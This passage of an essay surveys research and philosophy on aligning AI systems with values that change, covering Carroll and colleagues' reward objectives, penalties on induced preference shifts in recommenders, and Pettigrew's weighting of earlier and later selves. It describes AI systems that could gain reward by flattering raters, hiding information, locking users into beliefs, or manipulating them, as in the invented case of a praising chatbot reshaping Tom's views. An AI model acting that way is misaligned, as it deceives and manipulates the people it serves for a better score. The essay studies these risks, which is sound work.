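| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, subject to $P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{noop})$, where $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states | With all influence forbidden, it is safe to please people in the moment | Forbids helpful influence too, and may permit little except inaction |
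| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Influence can pay within one step, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for chosen values $\theta^*$ | Some values are the right ones to use | Somebody has to choose them, and the system can still push people away from them |
| Pareto rule | $EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop})$ for every reachable $\theta$, with ties broken by Pareto efficiency | The AI should act only if all possible selves would rather have it than not | Inaction is often the only policy that passes |

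Carroll and colleagues argue that several of these objectives are already in use, though nobody chose them with changing values in mind. Recommenders trained on clicks over long periods roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information. Both matches are approximate and depend on many simplifying assumptions.

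The Pareto rule is their own proposal. A policy passes if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could come to hold. This test extends one that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for single nudges. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all of them think that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, although this changes what Taylor wants. By Bob's original values, every showing is worse than inaction, so the AI has to do nothing.

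Carroll and colleagues applied the eight objectives to five small examples and labelled the resulting behaviour as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. They stress that these labels are their own moral judgements. The constrained objective and the Pareto rule were the only two that never led to behaviour they labelled undesirable. But the constrained objective led to the default action in all five examples, and the Pareto rule in four.

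The Pareto rule also has a problem with extreme selves, because it gives a veto to every reachable set of values, however unlikely, including values that only an outrageous policy would produce. If months of manipulation could turn Taylor into someone who resents all advice, that person's objection would prevent the AI from giving any career advice now, although nobody intends to manipulate Taylor.

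### Lock-in and its opposite

Initial reward is the closest of the eight to a fixed value system. It uses only people's initial values to evaluate outcomes, but their later values still affect the result because they influence what people do.

A thought experiment based on the cooking game *Overcooked* illustrates this. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person's reward is the game score plus $\theta$ for each onion delivered and $1-\theta$ for each plate delivered, where $\theta$ is a value weight. Doing a task makes the person like it more, so each onion moves $\theta$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta)$ and each plate moves it to $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta$.

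Suppose the person starts at $\theta=0$ and cares only about the score and the plates. She passes some onions and could drop one into a pot with almost no effort, which would help the score. This would raise $\theta$ to 0.5, and she would then spend more time on onions, which are worth less by her initial values. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore blocks her way to the pot, preventing the experience that would have changed her values.

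This is the formal version of lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the best policy by those values is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow loses interest, the system works to revive it.

Retraining the system on Bob's latest values may not help. When the designers ask him again, he is still a believer and says he wants more of the same, just as people who had lived under norm A favoured A in the follow-up survey. Retraining could still work if other influences, such as Bob's friends, changed his mind between rounds and someone happened to ask him before the system changed it back.

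The problem is worse if the system's owner has other aims. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts its users towards commercially or politically valuable preferences and then appears to give them what they want.

A system that maximises initial reward can also push people away from the values that reward is meant to protect. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can persuade him to aim for three by frightening him about dehydration. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, and his score by his initial values rises from -1 to 0. By his new values, the same two units score -5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues show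 that a system can make someone arbitrarily miserable by their later values while doing ever better by their earlier ones.

A fixed alignment score becomes a risk when a system that can affect people in many ways searches for whatever raises the score. A designer who uses one to compare three tax rates does not create this risk, because the designer cannot block anyone's path to the onions.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

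Before developing the general model, some of the same researchers tried to measure and discourage influence in recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time $t$ by a vector $u_t$ and each item of content by a vector $x$. The value of the item to the user is $u_t^{T}x$, so $u_t$ works like a list of weights on features of the content.

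A company can observe what users click on, but not $u_t$. The researchers therefore assume a known rule for how people with given preferences choose from a list. They then train a neural network on past interactions to estimate the user's next preferences, by checking whether those preferences predict the next choice. Before releasing a new recommender, the company can run it on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

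To judge the result, the researchers compare it with "safe shifts", changes that a designer has reason to trust. A crude version trusts only the user's initial preferences. A better one uses the way preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations. If $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item chosen under recommender $\pi$, the distance from the safe shifts is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[(x_t^{\pi})^{T}u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{T}u_t^{safe}\Big]$$

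The first term is the value of the chosen items under the preferences the recommender produced, and the second is their value under the safe preferences. A large $D$ means that users are satisfied mainly because their preferences have changed.

In a simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. By the researchers' metric, it did 35% worse than a myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. The penalised recommender's lead is not surprising, since it was trained to do well on this kind of metric. A more encouraging result is that the network predicted shifts almost as well as a method that knew the true rule for how preferences changed. But the users were also simulated, and their preferences followed a theoretical model.

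If the penalty subtracts all of $D$ from the total real-time value, the first term cancels and only the value by the safe preferences is left. When natural changes are treated as the safe ones, this is the natural shifts objective. A heavier penalty would reward a recommender for making users dislike what it shows them, because $D$ is negative when the safe preferences rate the items higher than the new preferences do.

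### Scoring a norm by the eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues write about the policies of AI systems. They say only that their model seems easy to adapt to a society's aggregated preferences. The text below applies their objectives to norms, replacing the policy with a norm, the cognitive state with the weight on equality, and inaction with keeping the existing norm.

Suppose the town from the earlier examples now lives under norm C, which scores 0.17 whatever the weights are. The town is deciding whether to switch to norm A or norm B for the next three periods. The weight on equality is 0.40 in the first period. In the other two periods, it rises to 0.50 if the town keeps norm C or switches to B, and falls to 0.30 if the town switches to A. Each norm's score on each single value stays the same throughout. The table gives averages per period.

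| Objective | Values used to score the norm | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held in each period under that norm | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 | A |
| Final | Those held at the end under that norm | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.17 | A |
| Initial | Those held at the start | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 | A |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had under C | 0.173 | 0.187 | 0.170 | B |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the norm may not alter the course of values | Excluded | 0.19 | 0.17 | B |
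| Myopic | Those held in the first period, for that period only | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 | A |
| Privileged | A weight chosen by the designer, here 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 | B |
| Pareto rule | All of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 | Fails at 0.50 | Fails at 0.30 and 0.40 | Passes | C |

The eight objectives recommend all three norms between them, although nobody disputes a single fact about what the norms do.

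A already ranks first by the initial values, so its success under real-time reward can't be attributed entirely to influence. The incentive to influence values appears if the town's weight starts at 0.46. By that weight, B scores 0.184 and A only 0.178. Real-time reward still picks A, by 0.25 to 0.19, because A lowers the weight to 0.30 and then scores well by the changed values. A search for the best-aligned norm that updated the weights and could predict how they would move would also pick A, even if nobody intended to change the town's values.

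Adding the penalty from the recommender study would prevent this. If the town again starts at 0.40, A's distance from the natural course is 0.14 in each of the last two periods, or 0.28 in total. The penalty therefore lowers A's total from 0.80 to 0.52, below B's 0.56.

The result of the constrained objective depends heavily on how "influence" is defined. B raises the weight on equality by 0.10, but this doesn't count as influencing anyone, because C would have done the same. If C left the weight at 0.40, the constraint would exclude B as well, and the town would keep its current norm.

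### Doing nothing

Three of the eight objectives need a description of what would happen if the system did nothing, as do the penalty and the definition of influence. Carroll and colleagues admit that such a description is hard to provide in practice. For social media, researchers have compared an algorithm with a feed in reverse chronological order, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. Each comparison can give a different estimate of how much the algorithm influenced people.

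A society can't switch off its norms the way someone can switch off an AI assistant. Repealing a tax is itself a change in the rules, and keeping the tax also affects people. If a town has had the same tax for fifty years, that tax may have strongly influenced how much weight its residents now give to equality. Calling it "natural" to keep the tax exempts the existing norm from a test that every alternative has to pass.

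The choice of baseline alone can determine which norms the Pareto rule permits. In the table, C is the only norm that passes, because the rule compares A and B with C. Suppose the designer instead compares all three with a world that has none of them and scores 0 on both values. Each norm then beats the baseline at every weight, and none is at least as good as another at all three weights, so the Pareto rule permits any of them.

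A designer could try several baselines and see whether the recommendation changes. B passes the natural shifts objective if the weight would rise to 0.50 without B, but if the weight would stay at 0.40, B fails and A scores higher. If plausible baselines lead to different recommendations, the claim that a norm respects the natural course of people's values has little content.

The model also represents a change in a society's membership in the same way as a change in its members' values. If the membership has changed, the earlier and later values belong to different people, and it is less clear why a norm should have to satisfy both.

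### The same mathematics, different verdicts

Carroll and colleagues argue that the right objective might be impossible to identify from the model, even with a good baseline and exact knowledge of how people's values would respond. In their example, an AI personal trainer can either encourage Diana to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want encouragement. Once it has got her moving, she is glad of it and wants the AI to encourage her in future, even when she is too tired to want it.

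Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, with encouragement in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone and that it may well be right to encourage Diana. If so, any objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions gives the wrong answer in at least one of the two cases. An AI that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps influences both of them, and one that follows the Pareto rule leaves both alone.

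The model seems incomplete, and a better one would include whatever makes the two cases different. That difference probably lies in how the change came about, for example in whether the AI misled the person. But a reward function in this model evaluates only actions and states of the world, so it can't directly express that someone minds being changed in a certain way. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from one set of values to another. This would let Bob object to becoming a believer, but the altered Bob could approve of the same move, so one would still have to choose between the two evaluations.

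Scoring norms leaves the same gap. If the law that makes incomes public and the misleading advertising campaign raised the weight on equality by the same amount, all eight objectives would treat the two changes alike.

The reward functions are also harder to obtain than the examples suggest. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever a good learning method would infer about them at the time, and they assume for their analysis that these functions are known. But how people are asked can affect what they answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed the interface and the training they gave people to make the preferences people expressed fit a learning algorithm's assumptions. The interface changes produced statistically significant shifts in only some conditions, so this is modest evidence. Still, a designer who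 finds a new $\theta$ after redesigning a questionnaire can't be sure that anyone's values have changed.

More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go beyond choosing among reward functions and treat alignment as a problem of control over how preferences develop. They divide preferences into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and abstract values, whereas the $\theta$ of the earlier model can combine all of these with a person's mood. This division would help with Diana, whose tiredness affects what she wants this evening but perhaps not what she values. It would help less with Bob if his new beliefs become part of his identity.

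Kanwal and Tran want the development of people's values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on good evidence, protected against manipulation and empowering. Some of these conditions concern how a change came about, which Bob's and Diana's numbers leave out. But it is much harder to compute whether the conditions are met than to add up rewards. A believer in conspiracy theories, such as Bob, may endorse his new values on reflection and be convinced that the evidence supports them, so somebody else would have to judge whether the conditions were met.

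## Weighing earlier and later values against each other

Whether Bob's original or altered self should judge what happens to him is a version of an old question about prudence. Bricker, in *Prudence*, holds that whether someone led a prudent life depends on that person's own concept of the good, which keeps changing as the person does. Under initial reward and final reward, two of the objectives for AI systems, a single self makes the judgement. Some philosophers think instead that all of a person's selves should count, and that a choice that changes someone's values should combine the wishes of those selves, much as an election combines the wishes of different people.

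### The poet and the nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) recalls that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. He later lost the desire, and he asks whether the earlier desire still gives him a reason to write poems.

Most changes of taste are easier to handle than this. Pettigrew (2018) imagines someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a manuscript published as a book in 2019. If they order on Monday for Friday, they should order chocolate, because they want pleasure throughout the week and only its source changes. The young Parfit, however, did not want whatever would please his older self.

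In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian socialist will one day inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense a different person and can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

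Many people would set aside the poet's ambition but side with the young nobleman, although both cases set an earlier self against a later one. The promise or the benefit to the peasants may explain this difference. The nobleman's case therefore doesn't show that earlier values outrank later ones in general.

### One person as a group of selves

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so the conservation job would suit her better. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more and be happy there.

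Pettigrew argues that Aneri should not simply use the values she has now. Her present self would then be a tyrant, never letting her leave her current values unless leaving served them. He also thinks it would be unfair, and he explains why by comparing values with beliefs. If you decide for a group whose members share the same aims but disagree about the facts, you can listen to everyone, revise your own beliefs and act on them. This wrongs nobody, because everyone was seeking the same truth. If the members have different aims, acting on your own ignores what the others care about, however carefully you listened.

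This argument assumes that values don't aim at truth the way beliefs do. Someone who thinks they do would treat Aneri's later values as evidence about what is worth caring about, and might find the evidence poor. Pettigrew finds this view implausible because it requires there to be a correct answer to exactly how much better self-direction is than conformity. But his own view is a problem for anyone interested in moral learning, because it gives a later value a claim on the grounds that a later self holds it, whether or not that self has learned anything.

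He also rejects adding up how satisfied each self is with its own moment, which is roughly what real-time reward does. The whole time she is writing a book, a novelist might want to have finished it, and then stop caring about it on the day she finishes. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it is surely reasonable for her to write the book. Asking which values a person would like to have doesn't help either, because that preference can change along with the values.

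Pettigrew's solution is a weighted average in which each self rates the whole course of events:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{i}\lambda_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a,w_s)$$

A state $s$ specifies how the world goes, $w_s$, and how the person's values develop. $P(s\mid a)$ is how likely the chooser now thinks that state is if they choose $a$. $U_{s,i}$ is the utility that the self at time $i$ assigns to that whole course of events, and $\lambda_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights in each state sum to 1.

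In Pettigrew's example, Aneri now gives the police career a utility of 3 and the conservation career a utility of 5. If she joins the police, her later self will give that career 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of $\lambda$ and her later self a weight of $1-\lambda$, the police career scores $3\lambda + 10(1-\lambda)$ and the conservation career scores 5.

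| Weight on present Aneri | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 5 | Conservation |
| 5/7, or about 0.71 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.50 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |

The verdict also depends on the 10, which looks too high. In the story, police work suits the later Aneri only very slightly better than conservation suits the present one. With a 6 instead, she should join the police only if her present self has a weight below one third.

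### Lives that nobody leads

If Aneri joins the police, her later self will rate the conservation career only 1. The calculation leaves out that rating because she won't be pursuing that career. Bykvist (2006) had already argued for leaving out such ratings in *Prudence for Changing Selves*. His example is someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. They will regret either choice, so regret can't help them decide. Bykvist counts only how you feel about a life while you are leading it.

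Suppose someone would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8 if married, and marriage at 5 and single life at 3 if single. Under Bykvist's principle, we compare the married self's rating of marriage (6) with the single self's rating of single life (3), so marriage is better. Applied to Aneri, the principle seems to favour joining the police, 10 to 5, but Pettigrew also counts what she thinks of the job before she takes it.

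The same principle would change how a designer surveys people about a norm. A designer who asks residents whether they prefer their tax to the alternative is asking them to rate a life they aren't leading. The designer can avoid this by asking how good life is under the tax, but then has to compare answers from people with different values. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, accepts that it is hard to find a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it aren't stable.

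The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), questions whether Aneri could know the later numbers. Some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned without them, and some also change what we value. Having a child can do both. People who have never been parents can't know what it will be like for them, so they have no utility to put into the formula. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to find out what it is like and who they would become.

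Pettigrew treats the unknown utility as one more uncertain fact. If Aneri thinks her later self is equally likely to rate the police career at 10 or at 2, she can use the average, 6. She might estimate these chances from what other officers say. Paul objects that a person who bases such a choice on statistics about strangers isn't choosing authentically.

This objection is weaker against a town council, which ought to rely on statistics about people when it chooses a tax. But the council still needs evidence from people who have lived under a similar norm, and no such people exist if the norm is really new.

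### What fixes the weights

Pettigrew finds very few rational constraints on the weights. He doesn't require equal weights, since a person who had to count every past and future self equally might feel alienated from their own decisions. He does think some weights are more reasonable than others, based on Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness. As *Persons in Prospect* explains, two selves are directly connected if, for example, the later one remembers what the earlier one experienced, carries out its intention, or still has its beliefs and desires. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share our values and to selves who share our memories and beliefs, who are usually closer in time.

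Sacrifices also connect earlier and later selves. Blandine, another of his characters, spent years preparing to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and to study so that she would have other skills to live on. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Without her earlier efforts she would have no university place to accept, so it seems reasonable for her to give some weight to her past selves' wishes. On this view, whether the poet's old ambition still matters depends partly on what he gave up for it as a young man and whether he benefited later.

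If the weights change over time, so can a person's preferences. Someone who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon may pay for a ticket to the first and then switch to the second, which was free all along. Someone who preferred the second musical all day would have saved the money. Pettigrew denies that the switch makes the person irrational, because no other set of preferences would do better in every choice the person might face. His defence applies to a person who makes a bad purchase, but it doesn't justify an alignment score that rises every time society's values change and then return to where they started, because such a score shows an improvement that never happened.

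Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that a theory which leaves the weights so open gives little practical guidance. She discusses Pettigrew's case of Fernando, who can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now but knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew says he should make the promise, since his present self is closer to him than his retired self. Burri then reverses the case with Fernanda, who now prefers to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better.

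One could give morally better values more weight, and Burri notes that Pettigrew's theory has room for this. But then the moral judgement decides the case, and the formula only records it. (Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.)

### When the later selves are other people

Pettigrew's weights apply to the selves of one person. Extending them to a whole society is an inference, and each kind of connection causes problems in that case.

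The argument from sacrifice is the easiest to extend to groups, because Pettigrew already states its principle for them. He holds that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by others should give some weight to what those others wanted. A town might therefore owe some weight to the wishes of the generation that paid for its library. But future residents haven't sacrificed anything for the present ones, so the principle gives the town no reason to consider what future residents will want.

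Shared memories don't give it one either. The residents of 2126 will remember almost nothing that today's residents have experienced. Pettigrew ties the weights to connectedness itself, which can fall to zero even along the chain of overlapping generations that links the two groups.

Giving less weight to later values because they disagree with earlier ones would be harder to justify for a group than for one person. Aneri might be protecting her integrity when she gives less weight to a later self who disagrees with her, but a council that gave newcomers less weight because they disagreed with existing residents would be denying them an equal say.

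A norm can affect who lives in a town, which complicates the seemingly fairer option of giving everyone's values equal weight. Suppose a town has 100 residents who all give equality a weight of 0.46. Norm A attracts 100 newcomers who give it 0.14, and norm B attracts 100 who give it 0.54. Nobody changes their mind, yet the average weight becomes 0.30 under A and 0.50 under B. By the values of the people who then live there, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.20. The council could therefore get a higher alignment score by choosing A for the newcomers it attracts, even though the original residents preferred B, by 0.184 to 0.178.

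Over several generations, a norm can also affect who is born. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she didn't wait. But she would be just as glad of the other child, so the two later ratings cancel out and her present preference for waiting determines what she should do. Similarly, if a population exists only because of a norm, its approval is weak evidence for that norm if another population would have approved of its own norm just as much.

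The formula's result also depends on how finely the states are described. In an example about adopting a child, Pettigrew scores adopting at 2 and not adopting at 1 if the description covers only whether he becomes a parent. If it also covers whether the child is an introvert or an extrovert, and his values change as he finds out, the score for adopting drops to 0. He responds that the description should include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. A person might manage this roughly for their own life, but a council would have to know now what people will care about in a hundred years.

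### Selves who are easy to please

The most serious difficulty arises when we count the values of later selves and can also choose what those selves will value. Parfit saw a version of it in theories that measure how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires. He imagines offering someone an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The person will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which he will always supply. This would greatly increase their total of satisfied desires, but hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit's remedy is to count only people's desires about their lives as a whole, and most people don't want a life of addiction.

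Pettigrew's selves already rate whole courses of events, but his formula still has the problem. He calls it the Stoic objection, after the advice to change your wishes when you can't change the world. Suppose someone in an oppressive society has a past, a present and a later self, each with a weight of one third. If the person fights the oppression, all three selves rate the result at 6. If the person learns to approve of the oppression instead, the past and present selves rate the result at 2 and the later self rates it at $k$. Approving scores higher whenever $k$ is above 14, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

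One reply is to give no weight to values that are morally impermissible. Pettigrew allows for this but points out that it doesn't cover milder cases, such as a person who "sells out" for an easy life.

Pettigrew's main reply is to give a later self less weight the further its values are from the present ones. Whether this works depends on how fast the weight falls. In the example, the distance between the present and later ratings is $k-2$, and approval wins if the later self's weight is above $4/(k-2)$, which is a quarter when $k$ is 18 and a tenth when $k$ is 42. If doubling the distance halves the weight, making the later self more enthusiastic never changes the verdict. If the weight falls more slowly, approval wins whenever the later self is enthusiastic enough. Pettigrew says that the later self's greater enthusiasm and lower weight balance out in Fernando's case, but he doesn't specify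 a rate that would guarantee it.

The same problem arises when the town's residents stay but their values change. If their present values have weight $\lambda$ and their later values have weight $1-\lambda$, norm A scores $0.29-0.112\lambda$ and norm B scores $0.20-0.016\lambda$. The residents currently prefer norm B, but it scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.94.

Discounting by distance can change this result. Suppose later residents count for half under B, and weights are inversely proportional to the distance between later and present values. That distance is four times as large under A (0.16 instead of 0.04), so later residents would count for one eighth under A. The norms then tie at 0.192, and any steeper discount favours B. As Fernanda's case suggests, the discount protects the town against being made easy to please by giving less weight to all large changes, so it would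 also apply if the residents had moved to 0.30 because they had learned something important about the drawbacks of equality.

Another possible reply is to put every self on the same scale, with 1 for its favourite option and 0 for its least favourite, so that a self can't gain influence by being easier to please. Aneri's conservation career then scores 1 at every weight, because each self who leads that life likes it best. The police career scores $1-\lambda$, so it can't win, and it ties only if her present self has zero weight. Norm B would beat norm A in the same way. This removes the incentive to create satisfied selves, but it also prevents any later self from justifying a change that the present self opposes, which was Pettigrew's complaint about the tyranny of present values.

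These replies all leave out who is doing the shaping. Nudges steer people's choices without forbidding any option, and Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes testing nudges with his weighted average instead of relying on that approval. This at least takes the earlier values into account. But Aneri will have to live with the values she gives herself, whereas a council that adopts norm A gives new values to other people. The weighted average would be the same whether the residents chose the change or the council chose it for them. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) writes that philosophers have hardly considered what changes of preference mean for autonomy.

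## Telling moral learning from manipulation and adaptation

Pettigrew's weighted average gives a later value some weight simply because a later self will hold it. A procedural view would instead consider how that self came to hold it. On this view, an alignment score should count a value that someone reached by considering good evidence, but not an identical value that somebody else planted by deception. Value changes caused by the law that makes incomes public would then count differently from those caused by the misleading advertising campaign.

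Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling good changes in values from bad ones, and three invented cases help compare them. Clara lives in a country with a marriage bar, a rule that employers dismiss women when they marry. She approves of it, and her husband has a job that a dismissed woman used to do. A colleague introduces her to several dismissed women and shows her what became of them, and she concludes that the bar is unjust. Ines wants to be a surgeon, but no medical school in the country admits women. After some years she no longer wants to be one and says surgery is grim work. Tom talks to a chatbot every evening for months. It praises whatever he says, and he comes to believe that he has an exceptional mind and owes his friends less than he used to think.

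Most people would say that Clara learned something, that Ines adapted to what she couldn't have, and that the chatbot manipulated Tom, whether or not anyone intended it to.

| Test | Clara | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later self approves | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The earlier self approves | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reasons and accurate information caused the change | Passes | Fails | Fails |
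| The person could stop the change or turn back | Passes | Fails | Unclear |
| The new value survives reflection | Passes | Unclear | Depends on how he reflects |

### Approval afterwards

All three approve of their new values. Clara is glad she met the women, Ines is relieved to be rid of a hopeless wish, and Tom is grateful to the chatbot.

Users may even approve more often where the influence is most worrying. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such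 harm.

Regret is more informative than approval. Some users who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them later said things like "it wasn't me", which Sharma and colleagues count as a sign of actual harm. They detected no such signs that users' value judgements had been distorted, although between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort them. They warn that distortion may still have occurred. Tom wouldn't show any signs either, because someone whose values have changed completely has nothing to regret.

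Agnes Callard gives the later self a larger role in *Aspiration* (2018). In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet hear. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning that the person acting on them knows she only partly grasps the value in question. The student has been trying to become her later self, so that self's approval counts for more than the approval of someone who came to value the music without trying to.

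This explains how a person can rationally seek new values, but it doesn't fit Clara, who wasn't trying to change her mind about the marriage bar. It may fit Tom better if he thinks the chatbot is helping him become wiser, though people who aspire to something can still choose a bad teacher.

### Approval beforehand

The earlier selves would all have objected. Clara thought the bar was fair and didn't want to turn against it, so a measure that required her approval in advance would have locked in her support.

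The results improve if the earlier self judges the process instead of the outcome. Clara might well have agreed to change her mind if she met the dismissed women and found that she had been wrong about them. Tom is unlikely to have agreed to months of flattery. Ines's case is harder to classify, because someone who can't fulfil a wish might choose to be rid of it.

People can also approve of a bad process. A member of a strict sect might ask the other members to keep all doubts away from him.

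### Reasons, information and pressure

Clara learned facts that bear on whether the marriage bar is fair. Ines learned nothing about surgery from the schools' refusal to admit her. Tom heard many statements, but the chatbot would have praised the opposite opinions just as warmly, so its praise was no evidence for his opinions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version of this test for AI, in which a system could aim at what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder about what they value. The paper calls this a partial solution because people's preferences also change through drift, by choice, or through adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones.

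In "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress", a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, Elizabeth Anderson argues that information alone has rarely been enough to end an injustice. Good arguments against slavery had circulated for a long time, but people with power over others find it easy to ignore complaints about how they use it. On her account, organised pressure, including petitions and revolts by enslaved people, was needed to make others take those complaints seriously. Emancipation was then an experiment in living that tested the claims of slavery's defenders about life without it.

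A strict version of the test would reject any change of mind that a revolt helped bring about, because a revolt isn't an argument. Anderson instead looks at whether a process corrects for known biases, such as self-interest. One can often tell this without knowing the right answer.

By this standard Clara does well, since she gave up a view that suited her household. Ines and Tom do worse, since Ines adopted a view that eases her disappointment and Tom adopted one that raises his opinion of himself. But going against one's own interests proves little, because members of cults often do it. And the women who lost their jobs would benefit from the end of the marriage bar, but that is no reason to distrust them when they call it unjust.

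Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on circumstances in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people tend to narrow their moral concern when their surroundings show signs of a threat from outsiders, such as disease or competition for scarce resources, and can widen it when they feel secure. If they are right, values can improve because life has become safer, without anyone hearing a new argument, and leaders can undo the improvement by spreading false alarms.

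Buchanan and Powell also count dropping a mistaken prohibition as progress, for example when people stop condemning everyone who lends money at interest. So moral learning can also lower the weight of a value.

### Turning back

Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In Ammann's account, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. Ammann suggests that a change is legitimate to the extent that people direct it themselves and can slow, stop or reverse it.

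Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and goes to concerts until they love it, meets this condition. Someone who comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on them does not. A person whose video feed gradually fills with jazz is in between, because nobody forces them to watch, but the feed may weaken their ability to stop.

Tom is in a similar position. He can close the app whenever he likes, but he may want to less as the praise continues. Clara could have walked away from her colleague at any time. Ines had no control over the admission rules that changed her.

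Jon Elster uses reversibility in nearly the opposite way in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. People's wants shrink, without their noticing, to fit what is possible. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised. Adaptation also differs from learning, because it tends to reverse when the options change back. If a medical school starts to admit women and Ines wants to be a surgeon again, she had only adapted. Clara can't return to her old view so easily, because she would still know what she had found out.

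Ammann's condition is that a person can stop the process while it is under way, and Elster's is that the result does not reverse when circumstances change. Clara's change meets both, since she could have stopped it and it lasts.

Elster's test gives the wrong answer when an adaptation becomes permanent. Suppose the first school opens when Ines is fifty and has worked as a botanist for most of her life. She may no longer feel drawn to surgery, and her change would then look like learning.

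### What people give up

Martha Nussbaum objects that the psychological process alone can't show whether an adaptation is bad. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she points out that children who want to fly like birds soon drop the wish, and are probably better off for it. Their wants shrink in the same way as Ines's did. For Nussbaum, an adaptation is bad when people stop wanting something everyone is entitled to. Applying this test requires a list of such things, and hers includes bodily health and the chance to plan one's own life.

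She describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme to raise awareness, they demanded clean water from local officials.

Amartya Sen made a similar point with a 1944 survey from Bengal, taken the year after a great famine. Widows were a particularly deprived group, but only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers. An alignment score based on these answers would have shown almost nothing wrong with the widows' health.

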